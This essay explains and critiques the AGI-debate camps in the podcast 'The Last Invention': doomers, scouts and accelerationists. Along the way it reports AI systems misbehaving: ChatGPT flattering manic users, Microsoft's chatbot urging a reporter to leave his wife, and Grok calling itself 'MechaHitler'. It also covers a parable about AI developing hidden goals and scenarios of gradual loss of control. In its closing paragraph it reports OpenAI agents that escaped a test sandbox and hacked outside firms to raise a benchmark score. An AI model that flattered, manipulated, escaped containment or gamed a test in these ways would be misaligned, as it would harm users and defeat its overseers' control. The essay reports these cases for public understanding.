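# Doomers, accelerationists and scouts in Andy Mills's podcast "The Last Invention"

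## The podcast and how it divides the AI debate

Longview's *The Last Invention* is a documentary podcast about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can learn to do almost any mental task a capable person can. Andy Mills reports the series and Gregory Warner hosts it. The first episode came out on 2 October 2025, and four more that month covered the history of the field. In November, Mills and Warner gave one episode to each of three camps in the current debate: the "doomers" (6 November), who want to stop anyone from building superintelligence; the "scouts" (13 November), who want society to prepare; and the "accelerationists" (20 November), who want to go faster.

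Mills runs Longview with Matthew Boll, a podcast producer. Mills helped create *The Daily* at The New York Times, and his earlier documentary series include *Rabbit Hole*, *Caliphate* and *The Witch Trials of J.K. Rowling*. Warner was East Africa bureau chief for NPR, the American public radio network, and created the podcast *Rough Translation*. Longview says it prefers explaining disagreements to taking sides. In *How AI Will Save Humanity*, a November 2025 Digital Disruption interview, Mills calls debate his favorite subject and says he wants to help each camp make its best case.

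The makers first planned a short run. Sam Harris, a philosopher and podcast host, released episode 1 on his own show the day it came out, and his page for it puts Warner and Mills's *The Last Invention* (2025) at eight episodes in total. Further episodes included conversations with the columnist Ezra Klein and with Steve Bannon, and one in February 2026 on skeptics of the AGI race. The last episode about AI, released on 16 April 2026, was an interview with the man whom prosecutors had charged with trying to kill Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. By September 2026 the feed of Longview's *The Last Invention* was carrying a series on street homelessness.

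### AGI, superintelligence and the step between them

The camps argue about a machine that nobody had built when the series came out, so Mills uses part of the first episode, *Ready or Not* (2025), to explain what it would be. Kevin Roose, who covers technology for The New York Times, tells him that the companies are trying to build something much larger than a chatbot. Many of the people involved think that the human brain is a kind of biological computer, with neurons that fire and learn patterns, and that a machine that did the same would be a new kind of intelligent being.

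The "general" in AGI means that the system could learn new skills, as a very bright person can, rather than being limited to a fixed list. If told to learn everything about a lawyer's or a secretary's job, it would, which is why discussions of AGI turn so quickly to unemployment. Roose also reports that ten years earlier, planning for AGI had seemed about as sensible as planning a hotel chain on Mars. By 2025, he says, most of the people closest to the technology would have been surprised if systems better than humans at almost all cognitive tasks took more than about three years to arrive, and anyone who predicted 2040 was seen as a Luddite.

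Superintelligence (ASI) is the next stage. In the episode, it means a single system more competent at every task than all of humanity put together. Connor Leahy, a computer scientist who campaigns against building it, gives the example of semiconductors. No one person can make them alone, but humanity can because it has built a whole supply chain. A superintelligence could do the work of that chain by itself.

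Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, and others who share his worry expect AI research to be one of the first jobs an AGI takes over. The AGI would then work around the clock to build a better AI, which would build a better one still, and the process would repeat until it produced a superintelligence far beyond human ability.

People who fear this step expect that humans would lose control of what they had made and get no second try, since nobody could fix a system that outclassed everyone. Accelerationists expect the same growth in ability to bring new sources of energy and perhaps a cure for every disease. Without the loop, AGI would still upend the labor market, but the question of who ends up in charge would be much less pressing.

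### From a conspiracy tip to three camps

Warner and Mills begin the episode with Mike Brock, a former Silicon Valley executive who had worked with Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey. In the spring of 2025, Brock contacted Mills over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Brock believed someone was tapping his phone, so Mills went to see him in California.

Brock described a "slow motion soft coup" in which a faction in Silicon Valley meant to take over the United States government. He said the first phase was the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the body under Elon Musk that was firing federal workers. According to Brock, AI would replace those workers and eventually make all the important decisions in the country. He named alleged participants as senior as Vice President JD Vance and called the people behind the plot "accelerationists".

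Mills could confirm only part of this. Brock said he had briefed lawmakers in Washington, including Representative Maxine Waters, but Waters did not respond to Mills's interview request. Other claims began to look unfounded. Musk left the administration, and for a while the tip seemed unlikely to lead to a story.

Mills found that a faction in Silicon Valley does want AI to replace nearly everyone with a job, including government workers, and expects it to upend far more than American democracy. But its members say so openly. Mills counts Bill Gates, Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and most of the field's leaders among them. They describe a future of abundance, in which everyone has access to the best doctor and the best teacher and people might live 200 years. Mills therefore kept Brock's term, "accelerationists", but dropped his claim of a plot. This is a slightly odd way to introduce a camp,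 since listeners first hear its name as an accusation.

Mills then turns to the people alarmed by all this, whom he had followed for more than a decade, and briefly recounts their history. Eliezer Yudkowsky was once thrilled by the prospect of AI but has since co-written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Musk told an audience at MIT that building AI meant "summoning the demon", and pressed President Obama to regulate the industry. Hinton quit Google to warn the public. Reporters tended to ask him what would happen if someone like Vladimir Putin got hold of the technology, and he kept telling them that he meant a threat from the technology itself.

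Up to this point the episode has two sides, the excited and the worried. Then Warner asks what the worried people think anyone should do, and Mills replies that they have two approaches.

Some want to stop the industry now. They would make it illegal for a company to try to build a superintelligence and enforce the ban through the data centers that such work requires. A few go further and say nuclear-armed states should be willing to threaten attacks on data centers if a company is about to release an AGI.

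Others are "pretty much equally worried", in Mills's words, but think nobody can stop it, and some add that nobody should, because the benefits could be so large. They want governments, universities, research labs and the press to start preparing now for job losses and for the problem of controlling the machines.

### Where the names come from

Brock supplied the term "accelerationist". "Doomer" also has a hostile origin. One guest says the accelerationists coined it as a pejorative, and he or she rejects it, but some of the people it refers to have embraced it. Those who dislike it complain that it makes them sound like enemies of technology, when many of them work in technology and enjoy it; Leahy, for example, uses ChatGPT.

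They often prefer to be called "realists". Mills decided against that name because, in his reporting, everyone calls themselves a realist. That is a sound reason for a reporter, since a label every camp claims wouldn't distinguish between them, but it leaves this camp with the name its opponents picked.

Mills himself came up with the name "scouts" for the people who want to prepare. He took it from the Boy Scouts, whose motto is "Be prepared". He tried the name on William MacAskill, a philosopher in that camp and a co-founder of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good. MacAskill had been a Boy Scout for 15 years, and wondered aloud whether that was why he had taken this approach.

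### What decides who goes where

In "The Last Invention", a person's camp depends on what they want to do about AGI, not on how dangerous they think it is, though Mills never quite says so. Longview's summary of the first episode describes factions that want to accelerate AGI, stop it or prepare for it. Its newsletter headlines for the camp episodes were "Should Superintelligence Be Illegal?", "Can The Race to Build AGI Unite Us?" and "Accelerate or Die", and none of them concerns how likely a catastrophe is.

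Suppose two researchers each put the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at one in five. One, a doomer, thinks governments could enforce a ban and campaigns for it. The other, a scout, thinks some company or country would build superintelligence anyway, so she works on safety tests and methods of control. They agree about the danger but disagree about whether a ban would hold, which is a political judgment. Making the danger sound worse would therefore not be enough to bring the scout over to the doomer's side.

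In the first episode of The Last Invention, Hinton, Leahy and MacAskill all help explain the danger before the worried people split into doomers and scouts. A listener could not guess from their descriptions that Leahy is a doomer and the other two are scouts. MacAskill's description is as bleak as anyone's. He says human survival might come to depend on the goodwill of AIs, as the survival of ants depends on the goodwill of humans.

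By the same rule, frightened people can count as accelerationists. Mills told Digital Disruption that the men now leading the American race were among the most worried ten years ago, and he named Altman, Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In his account, they came to believe, one after another, that somebody was going to build AGI and that it was safest to get there first. Cynics attribute the change to greed, but Mills is inclined to believe the men's own explanation. Their motives hardly affect how they are classified, because they are building as fast as they can.

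Mills is not entirely consistent about this. In the same interview he sums up the accelerationists as people who say the fears are overblown, and Longview's September 2025 trailer similarly refers to people who "dismiss the fears". That is a view about danger, and it fits the lab leaders poorly. The scheme clearly separates doomers from scouts by remedy alone, but it defines accelerationists less clearly because it tends to mix a remedy with a low estimate of the danger.

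Mills says he found eight or nine ways to categorize the debate and narrowed them to the three camps that seemed most influential at the time. He left the skeptics for later because he did not think they were shaping the conversation closest to the technology. He did not sort the camps by political party, and he reports a wide range of political beliefs within each one.

Mills says that in the spring of 2025 he was somewhere between a doomer and a scout, and that he later came to find the accelerationists' case compelling too and decided to keep an open mind. Most of his personal circle were doomers when he started, and some have since become scouts. He calls Harris, who introduced the series to his own audience, probably "the most impassioned scout" he knows personally. In Digital Disruption's *AI's Most Dangerous Truth*, a January 2026 interview, Warner says he was hooked when he learned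 that the people making AI thought it might kill everyone. He is sure that some bad things will happen, but calls himself an optimist about extinction.

In November 2025, Mills told an interviewer that the scouts are not a compromise between the other two camps and have "their own place on the map". The interviewer still took the three camps for a spectrum with the scouts somewhere in the middle. A single spectrum from fear to enthusiasm doesn't fit the scouts, because they share the doomers' fear but are closer to the accelerationists on whether AGI will go ahead. They expect it to arrive, and some of them would not prevent it if they could.

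## Doomers and scouts: stop or prepare

Doomers and scouts have much the same fear, and Mills gives each camp an episode to explain what it would do about it. The doomers' episode comes first, and Warner opens it with a piece of history that doomers share with the accelerationists.

### From the Extropians to Yudkowsky

In the 1980s a group of libertarian futurists began calling themselves Extropians, after "extropy", their word for the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to fall apart when left alone. In The Last Invention's *The AI Doomers* (2025), Extropian co-founder Max More and the designer Natasha Vita-More recall that members of the group's online forum discussed colonies on Mars, living for hundreds of years and cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope that later technology can revive them. In 1986 More signed up to be frozen, and he still wears the tag. Members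 also talked a great deal about superintelligence, mostly with longing. They included Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Nick Bostrom.

Yudkowsky joined at about 15 and posted in the middle of the night so that his parents wouldn't know. He had dropped out of school and educated himself largely at the public library. By his early twenties he was running the Singularity Institute, eventually with money from the investor Peter Thiel, and speaking at conferences in favor of building AI. He told audiences that intelligence is the source of all technology, so a machine that could keep improving itself would matter more than any other invention. One speaker in the episode calls him "the original accelerationist".

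Yudkowsky still expects machines to outgrow people in this way, but he no longer believes that anyone could control the result. The episode covers his change of mind in only a few sentences, so Leahy's is easier to follow. Leahy was an accelerationist from about 16 to 19, a period he compares to his emo phase. Then he read a blog post in which Yudkowsky argued that something very smart would probably be hard to control, and he agreed immediately. He still thought AGI was decades away, and dropped his other plans only when he saw one of OpenAI's GPT language models. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, still calls himself a techno-optimist and wants more nuclear power and supersonic passenger jets.

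### Why Soares and Leahy want it stopped

Mills cuts between his interviews with Soares and Leahy, and their answers form one argument. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so somebody can explain what each line does. To make a modern AI, engineers instead run a huge amount of data through thousands of specialized chips, and an automatic process adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well. The engineers understand the adjustment process, but not the resulting numbers. Soares and Yudkowsky call such systems "grown, not crafted".

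One example is Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI. The company wanted it to sound less "woke". After the changes, and with some goading from users, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". The guests conclude only that xAI did not want this and could not adjust the model precisely enough to get what it did want. In another case, an OpenAI model put invisible characters into code that one of the guests was writing with it, which he thinks was probably harmless. Such cases are good evidence that developers cannot predict what training will produce. The guests rightly don't present them as evidence that the models had a plan.

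The guests next argue that an AI can know the right thing to do without doing it. Some people have become psychotic after long conversations with ChatGPT, and in some of the logs the chatbot encouraged them, telling users who seemed manic that they were brilliant and shouldn't listen to friends who wanted them to sleep. Yet if someone asks ChatGPT in the abstract how to treat such a person, it recommends sleep. This matters because a common reassurance is that a smart enough AI will understand what people want, and understanding may not be what is missing. The guests concede that these users may have been vulnerable anyway. Their point still holds, but it rests on a set of alarming transcripts and not on any measure of how often this happens.

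Soares retells a parable from the book to explain how an AI might get aims of its own. Two aliens watch early humans on the savanna. Evolution has in effect trained the humans to pass on their genes, so one alien predicts that, once they have technology, they will care single-mindedly about doing so, perhaps competing fiercely to donate to sperm banks. Humans instead invented birth control and junk food. They had acquired tastes that once led to health and children, and they kept those tastes when technology let them satisfy them without those results. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise have acquired tastes that produce helpful behavior now but different behavior once it has more power.

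The comparison is imperfect because a lab, unlike evolution, can test a model and retrain it. Doomers would presumably answer that tests only show how a system behaves while it is weak enough to test, and that nobody can work out the rest of its behavior from its parameters.

In the last step of the argument, machines that think faster than people, never sleep and can copy themselves would end up deciding what happens, much as humans now decide what happens to chimpanzees. The guests do not claim to know how, just as someone in 1800 trying to picture modern war would have imagined better artillery. One answer is that the end would be "quite unceremonious", with companies and politicians handing more and more decisions to AIs because those who did would beat the rest, until one day people found that they were no longer in charge.

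Mills asks whether it bothers his guests that every age has had its prophets of doom. The reply is that one has to look at the argument. When physicists on the Manhattan Project feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, their colleagues ran the calculation instead of discussing the psychology of doomsayers. That is a fair reply, but it also exposes the weakest part of the case. The physicists had equations, while the argument about superintelligence rests only on a chain of plausible steps, which is why the odds quoted in the same episode run from 2% to 95%.

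### What the doomers would ban

Soares and Leahy want an international treaty to stop the race to superintelligence, backed by national laws. Self-driving cars, medical research and today's ChatGPT would remain legal, but trying to build a superintelligence would be a crime, like making explosives in the backyard. They think Western companies would obey because "nerds are cowards" and no engineer will risk prison for Facebook, and that China could enforce a ban even more easily. They admit that an agreement between the two countries would be very hard to reach, but point out that Washington and Moscow reached agreements on nuclear weapons. They also want the United States to track AI chips and develop the means to sabotage any project that goes ahead anyway.

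That last demand recalls the remark in the first episode that some doomers would have nuclear-armed states threaten data centers if a company were about to release an AGI. The best-known text of this kind, Yudkowsky's Time article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), proposes something somewhat different. Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, including those by governments and militaries, and a limit on computing power that would be lowered over the years. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, the others should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

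The strike would target a country's computing cluster, well before any AI system was released, and would come only after an international agreement. Some readers thought Yudkowsky wanted nuclear strikes. *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism* quotes a reply in which he denied that he had meant any first use of nuclear weapons. Mills's summary is right that the proposal involves force, but it omits the treaty. The proposal is less extreme with the treaty included, though it still means attacking a country that never signed it.

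### The scouts' narrow path

Warner dates the scouts' camp to January 2015, when Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, brought the people building AI and the people worried about it to a beach hotel in Puerto Rico. In The Last Invention's *The Scouts* (2025), Tegmark recalls that the two groups rarely talked and thought each other crazy, reckless or unscrupulous. The guests included Yudkowsky, Soares, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, who would soon co-found OpenAI. They talked for three days with no reporters present, and Musk promised $10 million for safety research. The meeting helped turn AI safety from a taboo into an ordinary technical subject.

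Two years later the institute held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, which produced 23 principles. Altman and Amodei were among the signatories. The fifth principle was that teams should cooperate so that nobody cut corners on safety, and the last was that superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization". Tegmark finds the principles depressing to reread, because by 2025 the labs were racing each other and Amodei was arguing that the United States had to beat China. This is an awkward founding story for a camp that puts its hope in cooperation, because the promises held only while AGI seemed remote.

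Liv Boeree, a poker champion who studied astrophysics, explains this as a trap she calls Moloch, after the god to whom an ancient cult supposedly sacrificed its children in return for military power. Suppose two labs would both like another six months of testing. If one waits and the other doesn't, the one that waits loses its best engineers, who want to work on the newest model. Each therefore releases early, whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with an outcome neither wanted. Boeree says she knows lab leaders in this position and has some sympathy for them. She blames the trap for Microsoft's chatbot, which tried to get Kevin Roose to leave his wife, and for ChatGPT's spells of flattery. Carried further, the same trap leads to the doomers' quiet ending, in which everyone gives power to AIs to keep up with rivals.

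The scouts also worry that AI will obey a very small number of people, a danger that hardly comes up in the doomers' episode. Rulers have always needed others to work and fight for them, which has given ordinary people some bargaining power. If AI does every job and robots make up the army, a president or the head of an AI company could stage a coup with forces that cannot refuse an order. Preparing for AGI then means making sure, before work and the army are automated, that no one person can command them.

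Other proposals vary in how specific they are. In the first episode, Hinton calls for rules on testing and legal protection for whistleblowers, which a legislature could pass soon. Boeree, who calls herself a "wisdom accelerator", wants new institutions able to manage such powerful tools, but it is harder to say what a government would do to bring that about. She describes a "narrow path" on which humanity gets cures and abundance without pathogens and surveillance.

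MacAskill, who expects AGI in the early 2030s, takes some hope from the people who signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, who include Hinton, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei. They ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He notes that the heads of the oil companies did nothing similar in the 1970s.

### The price of waiting

The scouts disagree with the doomers most clearly about what happens if nobody builds superintelligence. According to the episode, about 100 million people die every year, many of them for lack of medical knowledge that a superintelligence could supply. The scouts think giving that up for good would be a disaster, and that even a delay of years would do terrible harm.

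The figure is too high. Our World in Data's *Births and deaths*, which draws on United Nations estimates, gives 63 million deaths in 2025. The correction doesn't defeat the argument, but the corrected number can be used to see how much the argument depends on the number of deaths.

If a superintelligence would have prevented every one of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay means 63 million deaths, or about 0.8% of the roughly eight billion people alive. Counting only those people, the delay is worth it even if it lowers the chance of extinction by only slightly more than 0.8 of a percentage point. But Yudkowsky wrote in Time that making superintelligence safe could reasonably take 30 years. At that rate, 30 years of delay would mean about 1.9 billion deaths, and it would have to cut the risk by some 24 points. Someone who puts the risk at 90% could accept that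 wait, but someone who puts it at 10% could not, because the wait could cut the risk by at most 10 points.

A scout who objects to delay on these grounds might therefore become a doomer if she came to think the danger was greater, unlike a scout whose only objection is that a ban wouldn't hold.

MacAskill's longtermism complicates the matter. He thinks that people not yet born count morally, perhaps as much as the living, and that they could vastly outnumber everyone who has lived so far. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, while a 30-year delay would only bring them the benefits later. On that view, even a small reduction in risk could justify a long wait, unless the wait were dangerous in itself or taught nobody anything about safety. The scouts hint at the danger of waiting when they mention climate change and war, but they would need to argue it at more length.

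Soares and Leahy do not ask for a permanent ban. One of them imagines a revolver in which, on the optimist's account, four bullets bring utopia and two are lead, and he wants the lead ones taken out before anybody pulls the trigger. Some campaigners go further. In a clip in one version of the doomers' episode of The Last Invention, their "primary demand" is a permanent ban on both AGI and superintelligence. The scouts' objection applies directly to those campaigners, while their disagreement with Soares and Leahy is about how long to wait, and for what.

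### Could a ban hold?

Both camps cite nuclear arms control as a precedent. Boeree wants the United States and China to exhaust every diplomatic path, and in November 2025 she complained that nobody seemed to be trying, at least in public. Her model is the disarmament at the end of the Cold War, when two enemies with more than 60,000 warheads between them found ways to verify each other's cuts step by step. If the precedent is as good as she thinks, it also helps the doomers, because a scout who cites it as proof that rivals can restrain themselves can't easily maintain that nobody can stop the race.

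The nuclear arms treaties may be a weaker precedent for an AI agreement than either camp hopes. They reduced stockpiles that already existed, and a country that hid a few warheads gained little. By the scouts' own account, a country that secretly built the first superintelligence might end up dominating the world, so the temptation to cheat would be far greater.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, raised a different difficulty in October 2025, in an exchange that Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *New Statement Calls for Not Building Superintelligence* (2025). Ball argued that somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible unless the world coordinates to prevent it, and that such coordination would require a global body holding "essentially unchecked power". For scouts, who fear concentrated power, that is an argument against the ban. Tegmark answered that people were right to demand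 an end to child labor before they had defined "child" or "labor". Ball replied that child labor is much easier to police than superintelligence.

Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, was more hopeful. He pointed out that President Xi had asked for an agreement with President Biden to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. That is somewhat encouraging, but a ban on superintelligence would require both countries to give up something they badly want, which the nuclear agreement did not.

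### Hinton, Tegmark and the call for a prohibition

Ball and Tegmark were arguing about the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a short text that the Future of Life Institute had released on 22 October 2025, between the podcast's first episode and the one on scouts. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it. It has more than 71,000 signatures.

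Hinton signed the call for a ban on superintelligence, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the same day. Soares signed too, though he would have worded it differently. Mills places Hinton with the scouts and presents Soares as a spokesman for the doomers, yet both have asked for the same prohibition. That is a problem for Mills's classification if the camps are defined by the remedies they support.

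Hinton can still be counted as a scout if the statement is read mildly. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signer: "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." Russell calls it a proposal to require adequate safety measures, which is close to Hinton's testing rules. Mowshowitz also considers it narrower than a pause, since work on ordinary AI would continue. But Soares and Leahy would let ordinary AI continue too, so the same reading brings the doomers most of the way to the scouts' position.

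Tegmark is harder to place with the scouts, even though Warner traces their origin to his meeting. As the institute's president, he promoted the 2025 statement with the words "experts want to ban it". He had already backed the institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked labs to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023) has his name a few lines below Leahy's. Yudkowsky complained that six months was far too little.

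Bostrom appears on the Extropians' forum, among the alarmed in the first episode, and in Puerto Rico as a witness to the scouts' beginnings, but Warner never says which camp he belongs to now. Among the guests in Puerto Rico, Yudkowsky and Soares went on to lead the doomers, while Musk, Hassabis and Sutskever went on to build the technology, so the meeting belongs to the history of all three camps. Boeree and MacAskill, the two people Mills interviews as scouts, fit the description of a scout much better than the man who sent the meeting's invitations.

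## Accelerationists: one name for several groups

Some of the people at the Puerto Rico meeting went on to build the technology. Mills counts them as accelerationists, but they are only one part of that camp. In The Last Invention's *The Accelerationists* (2025), he says accelerationists are all optimistic about AI but disagree about why anyone should race ahead.

The episode opens at AI for Good, a United Nations conference in Geneva that Mills and Warner visited in the summer of 2025. David Sinclair, a Harvard geneticist, talks about using AI to develop a pill that would reset a person's age, and his team imagines people regularly living to 120 or 150. A Dutch roboticist shows Warner a drone like a small moth, which could one day fly around greenhouses checking how much water each tomato plant needs. These cheerful examples are a weak argument for the accelerationists, since the drone doesn't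 require superintelligence, and Soares and Leahy would leave medical research and ordinary AI legal.

### Different reasons to hurry

One group is the heads of the big American labs, such as Altman, Musk and Amodei. They also fear AGI, but they want to build a safe version before someone else builds a dangerous one.

Investors such as Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen think the danger is overblown and worry that fear will slow human progress. In the clip that introduces Andreessen, the advice is to embrace technology, speed it up and deal with problems as they arise. Mills told Digital Disruption that he thinks the best accelerationist argument is one he often hears from Thiel. The argument is that a preoccupation with safety has left society stagnant, from how parents raise children to which technologies governments fund. Mills gives the example of New York, which he says has so much money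 but has built so little in decades that someone visiting a Japanese city wonders where the money went.

New York's troubles are decent evidence that caution can do harm, but they aren't evidence about how dangerous AGI is. Dealing with problems as they arise, as Andreessen advises, is a good policy only if people can repair their mistakes, and the doomers think that people would get no second try with superintelligence.

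A third group is socialist. Alex Williams, who teaches at the University of East Anglia, points to the billions of hours people spend on dangerous or boring work in mines and factories. He argues that a machine that did this work would free the working class, and he wants it soon because those workers are miserable now. He would leave the question of how society should organize itself afterwards for later. But if the scouts are right that automation would take away ordinary people's bargaining power, his side will be less able to settle that question later than it is now.

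Mills's two main guests are Reid Hoffman and Guillaume Verdon. Hoffman founded LinkedIn, was an early investor in OpenAI and sat on its board, and gives heavily to the Democratic Party. Verdon co-founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement against pessimism about technology. Mills calls both men accelerationists because they want the AI future to arrive as quickly as possible. Verdon embraces the name, but Hoffman dislikes it.

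Accelerationists disagree even about jobs. Williams hopes AGI will abolish much of today's work, while Verdon predicts plenty of new work in factories making robots, chips and solar cells. When Mills asks about mass unemployment, Verdon replies that growth and prosperity are the whole point of accelerationism, so a path to less prosperity would contradict its thesis. In this reply, he describes the movement's goal without explaining why it should expect to achieve it.

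### Hoffman's portfolio of risks

Hoffman accepts that AI adds an existential risk, but he thinks the people who want to stop AI are mistaken to look at that risk alone. Humanity already faces nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids and climate change. He treats all these risks, including AI, as a portfolio, and judges AI by its effect on the total. A superintelligence might help people deal with several of the other dangers, and Hoffman expects that on balance it would lower the overall risk.

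He gives no figures, so these are invented. Suppose that without advanced AI there is a 6% chance that something destroys humanity this century. AI would halve that to 3% but add a risk of its own, *a*. Humanity would have to survive both dangers, so if they are independent, the total risk is 1 − (1 − 0.03) × (1 − *a*).

| AI's own risk | Other risks, with AI | Total with AI | Total without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
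| 1% | 3% | 4.0% | 6% |
| 3.1% | 3% | 6.0% | 6% |
| 10% | 3% | 12.7% | 6% |
| 10% | 0% | 10.0% | 6% |

On these numbers, Hoffman is right only if AI's own risk is below about 3.1%. Even in the last row, where AI removes every other danger, a 10% risk from AI makes things worse overall. The portfolio argument succeeds at 2%, the lowest of the odds in the doomers' episode, but fails at 95%, the highest, however much AI reduces the other risks. The argument adds up risks correctly, but it can't settle the dispute between the camps, because they disagree about the size of AI's own risk.

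The halving is also open to doubt. AI might help terrorists make pathogens as well as help doctors fight them, in which case the other risks could rise.

Hoffman's comparison is also between building AI and not building it, whereas Soares and Leahy want to wait. If the invented 6% is spread evenly over the century, ten years without AI carry a risk of about 0.6% from the other dangers, against 0.3% with it. As far as survival goes, the wait is worth it if it cuts AI's own risk by more than about 0.3 of a percentage point. That is a low bar, and it makes the portfolio a much better argument against a permanent ban than against a pause. (The deaths that a superintelligence might prevent in the meantime are a separate cost, and a larger one.)

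Hoffman expects AI to lower risk and also to bring a "cognitive industrial revolution" that gives people mental superpowers, as the Industrial Revolution gave them physical ones. He co-founded Manas AI to look for cancer drugs. Mills reminds him that the Industrial Revolution also brought disease, pollution and labor riots, and eventually the ideologies behind the wars of the 20th century. Hoffman hopes for a gentler change this time but won't rule out a repeat. He wants people to work on making the transition shorter and less painful, and his model is Roosevelt's New Deal.

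### Who listens to a call to stop?

Hoffman's second argument would hold even if AI's own risk were large. He says that people have never met, agreed about a great danger and all slowed down together. They haven't done it for climate change, where the physics is simpler. He imagines a two-by-two grid that sorts people by whether they care about humanity and whether they would heed a call to slow down. He thinks those who heed it will mostly be those who care, so the call would slow them down while everyone else continues.

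This is a strong objection to asking labs for voluntary restraint. It is weaker against the law and treaty that Soares and Leahy propose, because a law also binds people who don't care. Hoffman would answer that nobody will agree to the treaty, but that is a prediction about politics, and the nuclear agreements that both other camps cite are some evidence against it.

He also doubts that anyone can make AI safe by thinking about it beforehand. A carmaker who tried to prevent every possible accident before selling a car would end up with a car that had six feet of armor and went five miles an hour. He thinks developers have to release something, see what goes wrong and adjust. He supports safety research, provided it fits into the progress already under way.

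Mills asks Hoffman about Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, who told Mills that he regrets his life's work. Hoffman replies that brilliant scientists can be wrong, and that some on the Manhattan Project feared an atomic bomb would break the Earth's crust. The doomers tell a similar story but draw the opposite lesson, because the physicists in their version could check the fear by calculation.

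### Verdon and the politics of fear

Verdon posts online as "Beff Jezos". Hsu, in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, introduces him as a Canadian physicist and quantum computing researcher. Verdon has since co-founded Extropic, which makes AI hardware. Mills says President Trump and Vice President Vance have both taken up some of Verdon's ideas.

He tells Mills that he started the movement because of a contagious pessimism he saw in 2021 and 2022. By his account, much of Silicon Valley belonged to effective altruism, which kept mutating until it became the doomer camp, and its outlook dominated the labs. He calls his project a defense against a bioweapon of the mind. It is based on "hyperstition", the idea that a fiction can come true because enough people believe it and act accordingly. On this theory, gloomy predictions can help bring about a gloomy future, so spreading optimism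 has a practical purpose.

Verdon's political argument is that frightened people give up their freedom to whoever offers to keep them safe, so institutions that want power have a reason to keep them frightened. These institutions add rules that stop people from trying anything new. He sees the result in the price of housing, education and new drugs, and in the difficulty of building a railway. In his view, a society that goes on like this will lose to those that adapt, so the choice is to "accelerate or die". He wants progress to be "permissionless", so that anyone can build something and share in the gains.

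Mills asks Verdon why he doesn't join the scouts, who want the same future but would first solve the problem of controlling AI. Verdon says he is glad that some people do alignment research but doesn't want it to become a cottage industry. He says people who tell every company to hire a safety department are arguing for their own paychecks. He also doubts that the research will achieve much, because its target keeps moving. He compares AI to the economy, which people don't control but which a central bank can influence by setting an interest rate. He expects AI to have a few such "control knobs", though fewer than people want. He thinks markets align incentives better than top-down rules do, but he would keep some legislation and some safety funding.

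The remark about paychecks applies equally to Verdon, who sells AI hardware, and it doesn't show who is right about the danger in either case. His comparison with the economy is more interesting because he concedes that he does not expect humans to control these systems forever. Markets restrain a company because it needs customers, workers and suppliers who can go elsewhere, but a superintelligence that could do everything for itself might need none of them. Verdon would have to explain why market incentives would still work on it.

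His fear of central power is easier to share. The scouts have a similar fear, and so did Dean Ball when he objected to a worldwide ban. But faster progress doesn't obviously spread power. Hoffman says in the same episode that only companies can assemble computing on the scale that advanced AI needs, which leaves "permissionless" progress in the hands of a few very large firms. The argument for "accelerate or die" also has a gap, because needing to adapt doesn't mean needing to go faster. The scouts propose to adapt by preparing. And if every country slowed down together, none would fall behind by doing so.

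### From warning to racing

In his November 2025 interview with Geoff Nielson for Digital Disruption, Mills says that each lab head came to want control of AGI before a particular rival got it. Altman and Musk worried about Google, Hassabis worried about Musk, and China was also among the rivals. The lab heads now seem to believe that "acceleration is salvation" and that they owe it to humanity. Mills says at one point that he isn't sure he believes this story. But he thinks the men's actions fit their words, and former OpenAI employees have told him that colleagues did talk over lunch about whether they might destroy the world.

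Lawfare quotes Anthropic's own version of this argument, which calls its work "a calculated bet". The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have labs focused on safety at the frontier. Each lab head who reasons this way races because he trusts himself more than the others. Even if they are all sincere, at most one of them can be right about who is the safest, and all of them make the race faster.

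Mills also noticed that the leaders' message to Washington changed. In 2023 Altman asked Congress to regulate his industry, but at a hearing in May 2025 nearly all the talk was about beating China. Mills told Nielson that the message could change again, and it did within a year.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

In January 2026, Amodei was still urging speed as well as care. Semafor reported that he had warned against both "doomerism" and dismissing AI's risks, and that he wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies.

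On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI paused its model training, and Altman said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development".

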